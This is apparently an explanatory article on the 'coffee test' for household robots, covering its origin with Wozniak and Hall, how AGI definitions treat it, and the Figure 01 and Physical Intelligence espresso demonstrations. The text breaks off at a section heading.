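# The coffee test for household robots: its origin, the demonstrations and the forecasts

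## How a remark by Steve Wozniak became a test

The coffee test is a proposed test of machine intelligence in which a robot must enter a home it has never seen, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee without physical help. It is also called the "Wozniak test", after Steve Wozniak, the engineer who founded Apple with Steve Jobs. Writers on AI use it as a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people across most or all kinds of task. "Narrow" AI does only the job its makers prepared it for.

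Most accounts credit Wozniak with the test. He "proposed" it as a benchmark, according to a question on the forecasting site Manifold about whether any robot would pass by the end of 2028. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* more carefully describes the test as "often attributed to" him. In 2007, Wozniak only predicted that no robot would ever manage the task. Two years later J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist and author, turned the prediction into a test with rules.

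### The 2007 interview

Steve Wozniak told *IDG Now*, a Brazilian technology magazine, that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". The interviewer had asked whether the age of intelligent machines was coming, and Wozniak answered that it was, but very slowly. He said that engineers could still hardly copy the way a person walks, and that each robot would be good at a single job. *PC World* ran an English text of the interview on 19 July 2007, and four days later Nick Lockwood quoted long stretches of the interview in a blog post, Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007).

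Wozniak presumably meant that no machine could do the whole errand as a person does it, rather than that none could dispense coffee. He listed the steps: walk to a house using some kind of vision system, step around things, open the door properly, go the wrong way and come back, find the kitchen, and pick out what might be a coffee machine. He estimated that a person spends 10 or 20 years learning all this. He said that nobody could program it into a computer, which would have to go through the same learning by watching how other people make coffee. He ended by saying that a pet is smarter than any computer and that artificial intelligence would never exist.

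That list already contains most of the later test. A robot that takes a wrong turn and has to guess which object is the coffee machine is in a house it does not know. But the word "unfamiliar" does not appear, at least in the passages that Lockwood reproduced. "Unfamiliar house" is Lockwood's own gloss, and Hall used the same phrase in 2009 when he paraphrased the interview. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay that Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, put the phrase in quotation marks and attributed it to Wozniak. The phrase seems a fair paraphrase, but it is probably not a direct quotation.

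In September 2007, Vizard (2007), in *Apple Co-Founder Looks to Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, reported from an event in Tampa that robotics had caught Wozniak's imagination and that he hoped for machines that ordinary users could program for particular jobs. He seems to have come closest to setting the coffee task himself in March 2015, when a journalist at a Chicago trade show asked him about humanoid robots. According to Weber (2015), in *What Does 'The Woz' Want?*, he challenged entrepreneurs to create a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup, which he thought a good goal for a 15-year-old inventor. That June he told a conference in Austin that machines were "going to be smarter than us", as quoted in ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, though Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, reports that he thought this was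 hundreds of years off. His enthusiasm has cooled again since. In *Technology legend Steve Wozniak surveys the IT landscape*, a Pictet Asset Management interview for the fiftieth anniversary of the first Apple computer, he said that AI "isn't intelligent".

### Hall's rules

In October 2009 Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term AGI, and Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee organised a workshop in Knoxville to sketch a roadmap towards AGI. Hall described the workshop in *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a blog post for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that educates the public about nanotechnology and other coming technologies. The participants wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do but a hand-coded narrow program could not. The classic candidate was the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Hall reports complaints that the test sets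 the bar too high and requires a talent for fooling a judge on top of basic intelligence.

Hall offered coffee. He called the task a *pons asinorum* for embodied AGI, that is, for a general intelligence with a robot body. The Latin means "bridge of asses" and is an old nickname for an early theorem in Euclid at which weak students got stuck. His rules run as follows:

1. The team puts the robot at the door of a typical house or apartment. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics.
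2. The robot finds the doorbell or knocker, or simply knocks.
3. When the householder answers, the robot explains itself, and it goes in once the householder invites it.
4. It finds the kitchen.
5. It locates the coffee-making supplies and equipment in the house.
6. It makes coffee to the householder's taste.
7. It serves the coffee in some other room.

The robot may ask the householder questions at any point. Under some of the rules it has to, since it has no other way to learn how somebody takes their coffee. Nobody may physically help it.

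Hall then described what robots of 2009 lacked. They would need to see well enough to get around, identify objects and perhaps follow a pointing finger, and they would need to understand speech and talk. Their hands would have to adjust as they worked, for instance when pouring from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup, and they would have to plan at every level, from the path of an arm to the order of the brewing steps. He thought the harder part was using all these abilities together toward one goal. Researchers define the task and set the scene in an ordinary robotics experiment, but in the coffee test, Hall wrote, "the robot has to find the problems as well as to solve them".

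Hall and eleven co-authors then published the test in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which repeats the rules almost word for word as one of seven scenarios for measuring progress. Hall had treated the test as a first hurdle, but the paper presents it as the equivalent of a Turing test for embodied AGI. It also spells out subtasks that Hall had left implicit. The robot must not collide with people, walls, furniture or pets. It must react sensibly if it has knocked on the wrong door, if nobody is home or if the householder does not want it inside. It must also improvise with incomplete equipment, knowing for example that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator does not.

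### Where the "average American home" comes from

Most people encounter a version of the test that is very different from the one with the percolator. In it, the robot enters an average American home and pushes the right buttons. Hall wrote "a typical house or apartment", as did Adams and colleagues. Muehlhauser's essay instead quotes a version in which the robot must "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee", which includes identifying the machine, working out what the buttons do and finding the coffee in the cabinet. Muehlhauser credits this wording to Goertzel and co-authors, writing in 2012, and mentions Wozniak only in a note, as the inspiration.

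By November 2019, Goertzel's name was no longer attached to the coffee test. The blog post *Possible explanations for the slow progress of AI research* (2019) includes it in a list of AGI tests as "The Coffee Test (Wozniak)", with a similar version of the sentence that adds a mug and water. The same list still credits Goertzel with another test, in which a robot enrols at a university.

The short version leaves out the householder, the conversation with her, her taste in coffee and the rule against physical help. It also drops the word "unfamiliar", which only "figure out" hints at, so read literally, an average American home could be one that the robot's makers had already mapped. It adds the assumption that the home has a coffee machine with buttons, whereas Hall's robot had to cope with whatever equipment the household owned. Later definitions of AGI and forecasting questions draw on one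 version or another, so two people who disagree about whether a robot has passed may have different tests in mind.

### Would only a general learner pass?

Hall's argument that making coffee would be a sign of general intelligence is partly about money. He grants that engineers could hand-code most of the skills, but a company that wanted a robot only for coffee would do much better to build a coffeemaker into it and ignore the customer's cupboards. The kitchen skills are worth having only if the same effort also produces the skills for other household chores, and the economical way to get all of them is to build a robot that can learn. If Hall is right, a robot that passes the test will be able to learn chores in general.

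Hall also considers a shortcut in which a team loads the robot with a database of every coffeemaker ever manufactured. He does not object, because he doesn't think it would help much. The movements depend on where the machine stands, how much room is around it and what kind of container holds the grounds, and storing a ready-made sequence of movements for every machine would be impractical.

This argument is too weak to support Adams and colleagues' conclusion that the test would be extremely difficult to "game". Cheating is a bad investment for someone who wants coffee, but it can make sense for someone who wants to pass the test, because passing a famous test brings publicity and investors. A team may therefore spend far more on coffee skills than the coffee is worth. Muehlhauser drew a similar lesson from driverless cars. He wrote that if he had been an AI scientist in the 1960s, he might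 have taken a car as capable as Google's for a sign that AGI had arrived. Google got there with "cheats" he might never have thought of, such as mapping almost every road in the country in advance, and the household equivalent would be a map of the home.

Two years before Hall wrote, Lockwood had raised a different objection to Wozniak's argument, which also applies to Hall's. He complained that Wozniak had leapt from "this task is very complex" to "this task can only be learned". People have to learn to walk because they are not born with the instructions, he argued, but once somebody understands the logic of walking, they can write it into a machine that will walk at once. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Kasparov had spent his life learning chess, but Deep Blue improved without learning because its programmers studied its mistakes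 and put in the improvements. Since much of a dog's ability is also built in, Lockwood expected engineers to build machines that could find their way around and recognise places and people without solving what he called genuine AI.

However, he said programming will do for a task of any complexity "as long as we can fully understand the problem in advance". Programmers can do that for chess, whose board and rules never change, but not for a stranger's kitchen they have never seen. This is what Hall meant about a robot having to find the problems. Adams and colleagues also use Deep Blue, but to make the opposite point, that it could not apply its skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it.

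So Lockwood's objection does not hold against the test as Hall wrote it, but it does when the team already knows the kitchen. Either the machine or the engineers may have done the learning, and a judge who sees only the finished cup cannot tell which. The strength of the objection depends almost entirely on how unfamiliar the home is.

The robot may, however, practise beforehand in as many other kitchens as its makers can find. Hall compares it with a 10-year-old child, who he guesses could make coffee in the vast majority of homes after a week of being shown how and practising in various homes with various methods. The 2012 paper states this guess as fact, but neither text reports that anyone tried it.

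### How present-day robots learn a chore

Engineers today rarely choose between Hall's two options as he stated them. Explaining what they do instead requires some robotics terms.

A robot is *autonomous* when no person controls its movements, whether from the same room or remotely. It is still autonomous if a person tells it what to do or answers its questions.

*Teleoperation* means that a person steers the robot's movements from a distance, for example with a headset and hand controllers, or by moving a second pair of arms that the robot's arms copy. People use it either to get a task done, in which case the operator does the seeing and deciding and the robot is a tool, or to record training data, which happens before any test begins. A teleoperated robot and an autonomous one can look the same on video, so viewers depend on what the makers disclose. Using a hidden operator is not disreputable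 in itself. Adams and colleagues allowed for hidden operators in another of their seven scenarios, a virtual student in a real classroom, where unseen staff could take over functions such as speech recognition, but they made no such allowance in the coffee scenario.

*Imitation learning* trains a robot to reproduce actions recorded from people. Commonly, a person performs the chore many times by teleoperation while the system records the camera images and the person's movement at each moment. Training then adjusts a neural network until the movement it predicts from an image is close to the one the person made. When the robot works on its own, it takes an image, makes the predicted movement, and repeats this many times a second. Wozniak came close to describing this in 2007 when he said that a machine would have to watch other people make coffee. Lockwood had noticed that people's knowledge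 of how to walk is "inexplicit" and that nobody can transcribe it into instructions, a difficulty that learning from recordings avoids. But the network is trained only on the situations in the recordings, so a small error can leave the gripper somewhere no demonstrator ever put it, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers typically start with a model trained on large amounts of text and pictures, then train it further on robot recordings, in the hope that what it learned about mugs and sugar will carry over to controlling the robot. Some instructions require the robot to infer what is needed. In one task from *VLABench* (2024), a collection of test tasks for robots that follow language, the robot is asked for a cup of sweet coffee "to clear my mind"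 and has to infer that it should add sugar. For a latte, it has to work out that the drink is black coffee plus milk.

*Transfer* is doing a learned task with objects or in places that were not in the training data. Muehlhauser mentions that people often associate general intelligence with the ability to carry learning from one domain to another. The coffee test requires a more modest kind of transfer, from the kitchens in the recordings to one that is not in them.

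Imitation learning also reveals a gap in Hall's argument. He assumes that a robot is either hand-coded to make coffee or able to learn any chore. A network trained only on thousands of recordings of coffee-making fits neither description. It has learned to make coffee, and may even be able to do so in new kitchens, but it can't fold a towel. Whether such a robot could pass the test is an empirical question that nobody could have answered in 2009.

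### Six conditions

Hall described the test as a scene with a door and a host, but a checklist makes it easier to judge a video or research paper. Six conditions cover the core of his rules, and some go beyond them.

| Condition | What Hall wrote | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The home is unfamiliar | A typical home, whose householder has no connection with the team | No information from the home in the training data either |
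| 2. The robot finds the kitchen | The same | No map of the home beforehand |
| 3. The robot finds the supplies | The same | No list of storage places beforehand, and nobody sets things out |
| 4. The robot works an unfamiliar machine or brewing method | Unfamiliar pots and cups, as an example of what makes the task hard | The condition itself |
| 5. No physical help or teleoperation | No physical help of any kind | No teleoperation |
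| 6. The robot serves a drinkable cup | Coffee to the householder's taste, in another room | "Drinkable" as the minimum |

Conditions 1 to 3 concern when the robot gets its information. Once it arrives, a householder may say where the kitchen is or point to the right cabinet. Adams and colleagues even expect somebody to direct the robot to the kitchen, with a gesture or by leading the way. But the robot must not have this information before it arrives. In *Being-0* (2025), a humanoid robot fetches coffee in its developers' own building, and its software locates it using a stored map that labels the room with the coffee machine. This is a sensible way to run a robot in a familiar building, but it fails conditions 1 and 2.

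The coffee task in *RobotAgentBench* (2026) starts even later in the errand. The machine and the cup are ready, and the robot has to find the button, press it, and press it again once enough coffee has come out. The experimenters vary the brightness, light the machine from the side or set off a brief flash while it works. The benchmark also has broader household scenarios, such as preparing dinner or hosting guests, in which the robot gets only a general request and has to infer the subtasks. For these it receives a "household memory" of the residents' preferences, routines and storage arrangements. Because the robot already knows where the household keeps its things, it skips condition 3 and, in effect, condition 1.

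Condition 4 has the least support in Hall's text. He would let a robot carry a database of every coffeemaker, and many households own the same few models, so a robot could, without cheating, encounter a machine it had practised on. His argument still needs the condition, because a robot that had rehearsed its movements on an identical machine could make a good cup without being able to handle a new one. But the 10-year-old with a week's practice would also encounter familiar machines, and a robot that failed only this condition would have come close to passing.

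Condition 5 extends Hall's ban to remote operation, which he did not mention. A remote operator touches nothing in the house, so on a very literal reading nobody has "physically assisted" the robot. But the operator supplies the perception and planning that Hall wanted to test, and he is very unlikely to have accepted that.

Condition 6 is looser than Hall's version. It omits the householder's taste and the second room, and the checklist also leaves out the doorbell and the introductions. A robot that failed only on those points would still have done what Wozniak said no robot would ever do. The word "drinkable" does rule out some failures that a short video can hide, such as a cup of hot water or a coffee machine started with no coffee in it.

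Hall does not set a pass mark or say how many homes the robot must visit, how many attempts it gets or how long it may take. The closest he comes to a number is the "vast majority of homes" in which he expected the child to succeed. A robot could meet all six conditions by making one good cup in one unfamiliar kitchen, and that could still be luck. To rule out luck, a team would have to test the robot in a fair number of homes and report its success rate, meaning the share of attempts in which it completed the task under stated rules about help and retries. People who later wrote forecasting questions about the test had to settle such details themselves.

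## The coffee test in definitions of artificial general intelligence

Researchers do not agree on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technology for systems that rival the human brain and could replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001 and suggested it for one of Goertzel's books. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions of AGI and related ideas. Legg and Goertzel meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, while OpenAI's charter requires systems that outperform people at "most economically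 valuable work".

Nearly any adult can make coffee in a stranger's house, but a program without a body cannot attempt it. Whether the test belongs in a definition of AGI therefore depends first on whether the definition covers physical work.

The coffee test's role in a definition of general intelligence also depends on whether the writer claims that passing is *sufficient*, meaning that any robot that passes must have general intelligence, or *necessary*, meaning that a machine that cannot pass does not have it. Either claim could be true without the other.

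### One milestone on the roadmap

The coffee test entered the AGI literature as a milestone. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, by Hall and his co-authors, arranges its scenarios on a chart of child development. One axis follows Jean Piaget's stages, from an infant's reaching and grasping to an adolescent's hypothetical reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and the tools of their culture. The coffee test is one of the points on the way to human-level AGI, an endpoint named after Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI.

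In 2005 Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the share of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress. His examples, from an American job bank, include paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counselor. According to Muehlhauser's essay for MIRI, Nilsson then required only that AI be able to automate these jobs, whether or not anyone does so, partly because many of them will disappear anyway.

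In another post for the Foresight Institute, Hall called the coffee test a special case of the "Nilsson Test", noting that one job on the list, maid and housekeeping cleaner, already includes everything in the coffee test. A machine that could do every job on the list could therefore make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but a robot that makes coffee has shown only that it can do a small part of one job. By Nilsson's definition of human-level AI, passing the coffee test is necessary but far from sufficient. Treating it as sufficient depends on Hall's argument that only a general learner would be worth building.

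Adams and colleagues also relied on more than one milestone. They listed 14 areas of competence, from perception and memory to emotion and the invention of new concepts, and wanted a full set of test tasks to cover all of them. By their rough gauge, a system that did well in half of the areas across several scenarios would have made very substantial progress, and one that did well in 90 percent would be almost at AGI. Their five sample tasks for the coffee test fall into four areas: communication, actuation (moving about and handling things), social interaction and reasoning. A real coffee errand would also require perception, memory and planning, but probably not much emotional understanding or verbal invention. The paper's description of the test as a Turing test for embodied AGI therefore seems too strong by its own standard. Adams and colleagues also concede that their list of competencies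 is most likely neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Goertzel's lists and the encyclopedia

Many readers probably know the coffee test from Muehlhauser's list of four tests, which he ranked from easiest to hardest: a Turing test in which a program must fool half the judges in 30-minute conversations, the coffee test, a "robot college student" test, and Nilsson's employment test. His quoted wording of the coffee test probably comes from a chapter by Goertzel, Iklé and Wigmore in *The Architecture of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2012). *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical study of how people talk about AGI, cites that chapter as an example of a definition that includes the test.

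Goertzel committed to the student test, writing that he will say somebody has created an AGI once a robot can enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn its degree. Muehlhauser is more tentative about the coffee test, writing that "perhaps" we should consider a robot that passes it to have general intelligence. Goertzel's survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), gives the Turing test and a robot graduating from elementary school or university as examples of relatively straightforward tests for full human-level AGI. It treats measures of partial progress as more controversial, and the coffee test seems to fit better among these.

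Wikipedia's editors credit the coffee test to Wozniak. In July 2022 the article *Artificial general intelligence* listed the same four tests and gave the short version of the "Coffee Test (Wozniak)", with "an average American home" and "the proper buttons". The entry had probably taken this form by 2019, because the blog post from that year has a very similar list, including "The Coffee Test (Wozniak)". The editors also shortened Nilsson's employment test. In a May 2024 copy of the article, a machine passes if it does "an economically important job" as well as the people who do that job. A single-purpose machine might pass this version, whereas Nilsson's test covered jobs in general.

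Academic authors also credit Wozniak. *Unsocial Intelligence* and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) both cite a 2010 *Fast Company* item titled "Could a computer make a cup of coffee?", and Morris and colleagues give the same year. Hall had published his rules in October 2009, so Wozniak was not the first to set the task, even if he set it himself in 2010. The strongest version appears in Scientific American, which describes the test as a proposal that AGI "will be achieved" when a machine can do the errand. Neither Hall's co-authors nor Muehlhauser claimed that much.

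### Marcus's arbitrary kitchen

In 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, offered to bet against him. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, defined AGI as any intelligence that is flexible and general, and as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. He then named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

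- watch a film and explain what is going on in it
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus described the kitchen task, which a question on the forecasting site Metaculus later took up, as an extension of Wozniak's cup of coffee. Cooking is much harder than making coffee, but the word "arbitrary" keeps the requirement that the robot work in any home, which "average American home" makes less clear. This requirement mattered to Marcus because, he argued, current methods do well in everyday situations, for which there is plenty of data, and badly in rare ones. Roads are much the same from one town to the next, but every home is different and has its own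 dangers, so he thought a general-purpose household robot would need far more intelligence than a self-driving car.

Musk would win if AI completed at least three of the five tasks, and in 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do it. He wrote that one or two successes would not satisfy the "general" part of AGI. Under his rules, the kitchen task is therefore not sufficient, and it isn't necessary either, because the other four tasks don't require a body.

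In a later bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, Marcus left out the kitchen task. The two men excluded physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely.

### Definitions that leave out the body

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss the coffee test and Marcus's list together. They approve of attaching a benchmark to a definition, but think it unclear whether passing all five of Marcus's tasks would be enough for general intelligence. They also note that cooking in an arbitrary kitchen requires a robot, unlike the tasks in most definitions. Their own framework covers only "cognitive" (non-physical) tasks, along with the ability to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help.

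"Levels of AGI" leaves physical tasks out of its definition, partly because most existing definitions do so and partly because the physical abilities of AI systems seem to lag behind the rest. It allows that a machine may need a body to acquire the knowledge that some cognitive tasks require, but in that case the body would be part of a path to AGI and not part of the definition. It also says that physical skills make a system more general.

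AI's lag in physical work is a poor reason to exclude that work from a definition, since including it would make the definition take longer to satisfy but wouldn't make it wrong. *Unsocial Intelligence* calls the exclusion "particularly mysterious", because physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests than other tasks, and treats the choice as a judgement about which tasks are valuable. Morris and colleagues themselves want benchmarks that use real tasks people care about, and making coffee is a better example than most.

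*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason for leaving out motor skills and touch. Its tests are meant to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and actuators, the parts that make a machine move. The closest thing to a manual skill in the tests is moving a pointer on a screen. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental range and skill at least equal those of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems in ten equally weighted areas. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in 2025, got 57 percent. Marcus, who made his kitchen prediction three years earlier, is a co-author.

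Hendrycks and colleagues may be right to separate mental from physical abilities, but the psychological theory they draw on does not make that separation. The areas in their definition come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups based on a century of test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a list of 16 such groups by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who is also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. The list includes tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities.

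Google DeepMind has since moved slightly back toward including physical ability. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, divide intelligence into ten faculties. One is "generation", the ability to produce outputs, which include writing, speech and the control of "a body or robotic actuators". They write that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten cannot match the generality of human intelligence. It is less clear whether a chatbot with no body lags in generation, because it might write better than most people and they leave open how to combine the scores within a faculty.

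Hall and Goertzel approached general intelligence through the body. Hall pointed to *Homo habilis*, or "handy man", an early human species named for its tools. He suggested that one path to full intelligence might follow the one evolution took, and the coffee test is a test of tool use. Adams and colleagues, including Hall and Goertzel, stress that human intelligence develops in a body with thousands of senses and muscles and in surroundings that react to it. Their list of competencies includes physical skills, tool use and navigation. In a preschool scenario based on Goertzel's work, they see significant value in using a real robot, though they think a virtual character could also achieve much.

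They let researchers "finesse" vision and fine motor control, with a human stand-in if necessary, so that work on other abilities need not wait for better robots. They do not say that a mind without a body is impossible. The Queensland Brain Institute reports a stronger view among some scientists, that intelligence as we know it is so closely tied to the body that building robots is the surest way to a truly intelligent machine. But that view, too, is about how to build such a machine.

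### Would passing be enough?

One advantage of the coffee test over tests on a screen is that a robot cannot pass it by trial and error. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that programs can solve ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that François Chollet designed to encourage progress toward AGI, by trying huge numbers of candidate solutions. On a real coffee machine, the wrong combination of buttons spoils the drink. A robot can rehearse in a simulator first only if it knows the conditions, which it does not in a stranger's kitchen.

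The advantage depends on the kitchen being unfamiliar to the robot. Some entrants in the 2024 ARC-AGI competition trained their programs on many artificial puzzles of the same kind, and entrants could run their programs on the hidden test set several hundred times. A team that could visit the test homes beforehand would have a similar opportunity to tailor its robot to the test.

Chess is a warning against inferring general intelligence from one hard task. Muehlhauser quotes Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. But Deep Blue could only play chess. Newell and colleagues had worried that a machine might play excellent chess by a trick as different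 from human methods as the wheel is from the leg, and so teach us little about thinking.

Nobody can rule out by reasoning alone that narrow AI could pass the coffee test with some trick. In a 2011 post on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben, Goertzel wrote that the only way to find out which practical tests narrow AI could solve was for many people to work hard on them for years. Hall's argument that only general learning would be economical is a guess about how that work would turn out, made before it had begun.

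Morris and colleagues rate systems separately for performance and generality. A robot that made coffee better than any person, and did nothing else, would be a "superhuman" narrow AI, the same category as the chess program Stockfish. A robot that could do every chore in the house would not count as general either, because their "general" column covers only non-physical tasks. *Physical AI* (2026) treats "physical AGI" as a separate goal. To reach it, a robot that could do many chores would also have to acquire new skills when its existing knowledge falls short, without being redesigned for each task.

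Passing the coffee test is therefore not enough to show general intelligence. In a truly unfamiliar home, a pass would be good evidence only that the robot can transfer its kitchen skills to a new place. Testers who wanted evidence of generality could keep the robot in the house and ask for other chores that its makers had not prepared it for. Adams and colleagues recommended something close to this, a few dozen related tasks in a setting that nobody has fixed in advance. A robot that made the coffee, then folded laundry and cleared a blocked sink, would give much stronger evidence of generality.

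### Must an AGI be able to pass?

Morris and colleagues write that finding tasks people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI. Making coffee in a strange house is such a task, and failing it would rule out a chatbot if they had not excluded physical tasks. Passing the coffee test is necessary under Nilsson's definition but not under Hendrycks and colleagues'. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025), which proposes five levels of ability for AI with a body, calls it "widely recognized" that embodied AI is either an essential pathway to AGI or part of its definition. That overstates the agreement, since Legg commits to neither position, either on his own or in the two Google DeepMind papers he co-wrote.

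The definitions leave open what failing the coffee test would tell us about a machine's mind. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter *Understanding AI* reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Such work takes abstract reasoning but no physical skill, so if Claude could not make a cup of coffee, weak abstract reasoning would be a poor explanation.

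The proof does not show that Claude is generally intelligent, because a system can excel at mathematics and still lack abilities that a 10-year-old uses in a kitchen. But it is evidence against the idea that machines, like the children in Piaget's theory, must master the physical world before they can reason abstractly. Adams and colleagues had placed their scenarios on a chart of child development, but declined to say that machines must acquire the abilities in any particular order.

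A reader who commented on Marcus's list argued that Marcus would have a very good chance of winning his bet even if AGI existed by 2029, because a lack of sufficiently dexterous robots could by itself make his kitchen prediction come true. Similarly, someone who cannot move their arms would fail the coffee test, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues' objection about the quality of actuators and sensors applies only while hardware is the obstacle, which teleoperation can test. If a person can steer a robot remotely, seeing only what its cameras see, and make coffee in a house unfamiliar to both, the robot's hardware is good enough. If the same robot fails in the same house when it acts alone, the software is at fault. The Queensland Brain Institute similarly considers robots such as Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas agile enough for household work,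 and blames their failures on how badly they make sense of the world.

Some of those software failures would still be hard to classify. A robot that looks for the coffee in the oven would have a cognitive problem under any of these definitions. One that finds the right cabinet but crushes the paper filter may only lack motor skill, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out and Burnell and colleagues include.

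## Coffee on a machine the robot was trained on: Figure in 2024 and Physical Intelligence in 2025

Robots can already make coffee by themselves on a machine that their makers chose and they have practised on. Figure, an American company that builds humanoid robots, released a video in January 2024 of its robot using a pod machine. Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models meant to control any robot, showed a robot using a professional espresso machine in November 2025. Neither demonstration involved an unfamiliar home. They are mainly evidence on the last two of the six conditions, whether the robot works without help and whether somebody ends up with a drinkable cup.

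### Figure 01 and the pod machine

Brett Adcock, Figure's founder, wrote on X that his lab had just had an AI breakthrough and that robotics was about to have "its ChatGPT moment". Soon afterwards he posted a video of the company's robot, Figure 01, and wrote that it had learned to make coffee after watching people do it. VIVE, which makes virtual-reality headsets, reproduced the posts on its blog and specified that the robot had learned to operate a capsule coffee machine.

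According to CyberGuy's *How this humanoid robot learned to make coffee by watching videos*, the demonstration took place at Figure's headquarters. A man asked for a coffee, and the robot answered "Sure, I can do that!" and turned to a Keurig, a machine that brews one cup at a time from a sealed pod. It put in a pod, closed the lid and pressed the button. The coffee news site Sprudge judged that it had operated the machine "more or less", because somebody had to position the cup and fill the water tank beforehand. Making coffee with a Keurig also takes little skill, since the pod already holds a filter and the right amount of ground coffee.

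Industrial robots have pressed buttons for decades, so the interesting claim was about how Figure 01 learned to do it. Adcock described the system as "end-to-end AI", with "video in, trajectories out", where a trajectory is the path the arm and fingers follow over time. He meant that the system turned camera images into movements without hand-written steps in between, which is usual in imitation learning.

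Figure put the training at ten hours, which Sprudge reports as ten hours of video. If a pod coffee takes about a minute, that is enough footage to show roughly 600 cups being made. But "ten hours of training" can also mean the time a computer spends adjusting the network, which would tell us little about the amount of footage. CyberGuy reports that the video Figure 01 learned from showed a person using the same machine, so on either reading the robot did not have to work out how to use an unfamiliar appliance.

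It is also unclear whether "watching humans" meant learning from ordinary footage of people's hands or from recordings of people steering the robot. Ordinary footage is much harder to learn from, because a robot's hand is built differently from a person's and a picture does not show how hard the fingers press. Physical Intelligence was still publishing research on how robots learn from videos of people in December 2025. If Figure 01 learned from ordinary footage alone almost two years earlier, that was a bigger achievement than making the coffee, but the video and Adcock's posts do not show that it did.

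Live Science's *This video of a robot making coffee could signal a huge step* called the robot's ability to correct its own errors a major milestone. That ability would matter a great deal because small errors build up in imitation learning. However, a clip of a successful correction does not show how often the robot needs to correct itself, or how often it tries and fails.

The same applies to the whole performance. If a robot succeeds in only one attempt out of five, a team that films ten attempts has about an 89 percent chance of getting at least one good take, and viewers cannot distinguish that take from the work of a robot that never fails. A short edited video also cannot rule out an operator off camera, or show what would have happened if somebody had moved the machine or left an old pod inside. None of this is evidence that Figure misled anybody. The video establishes little more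 than that Figure 01 could do the task at least once.

### Espresso from two fixed arms

Physical Intelligence published much better evidence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π∗0.6* how they trained a vision-language-action model of the same name (pronounced "pi-star 0.6") to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

The robot is a pair of arms with no legs or wheels. Each arm has six joints and a two-fingered gripper, and there is one camera between the arms and another on each wrist. The model receives the camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". It first names the next subtask in a short text, for example picking up the cup, and then produces the movements for that subtask, which the arms carry out at 50 commands a second.

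The task is a double espresso on a commercial machine, which is a good deal harder than a pod:

- pick up the portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the coffee
- put it on the grinder and grind the beans into it
- tamp the grounds, that is, press them flat
- lock the portafilter into the espresso machine
- bring over a cup, run the full shot and serve it

The robot has to do all this within 200 seconds, and dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee counts as a failure. It can also make lattes and iced Americanos and wipe the machine with a towel, but the team measured its performance only on the double espresso.

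Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains why the company did not train its robot on demonstrations alone. Copying people can fairly easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but getting to one that succeeds every time is very hard. For example, if the robot grips the portafilter at a slightly wrong angle, nothing seems wrong at first, but several steps later it struggles to lock the portafilter into the machine. A training method has to trace that failure back to the grip.

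### How the robot practised

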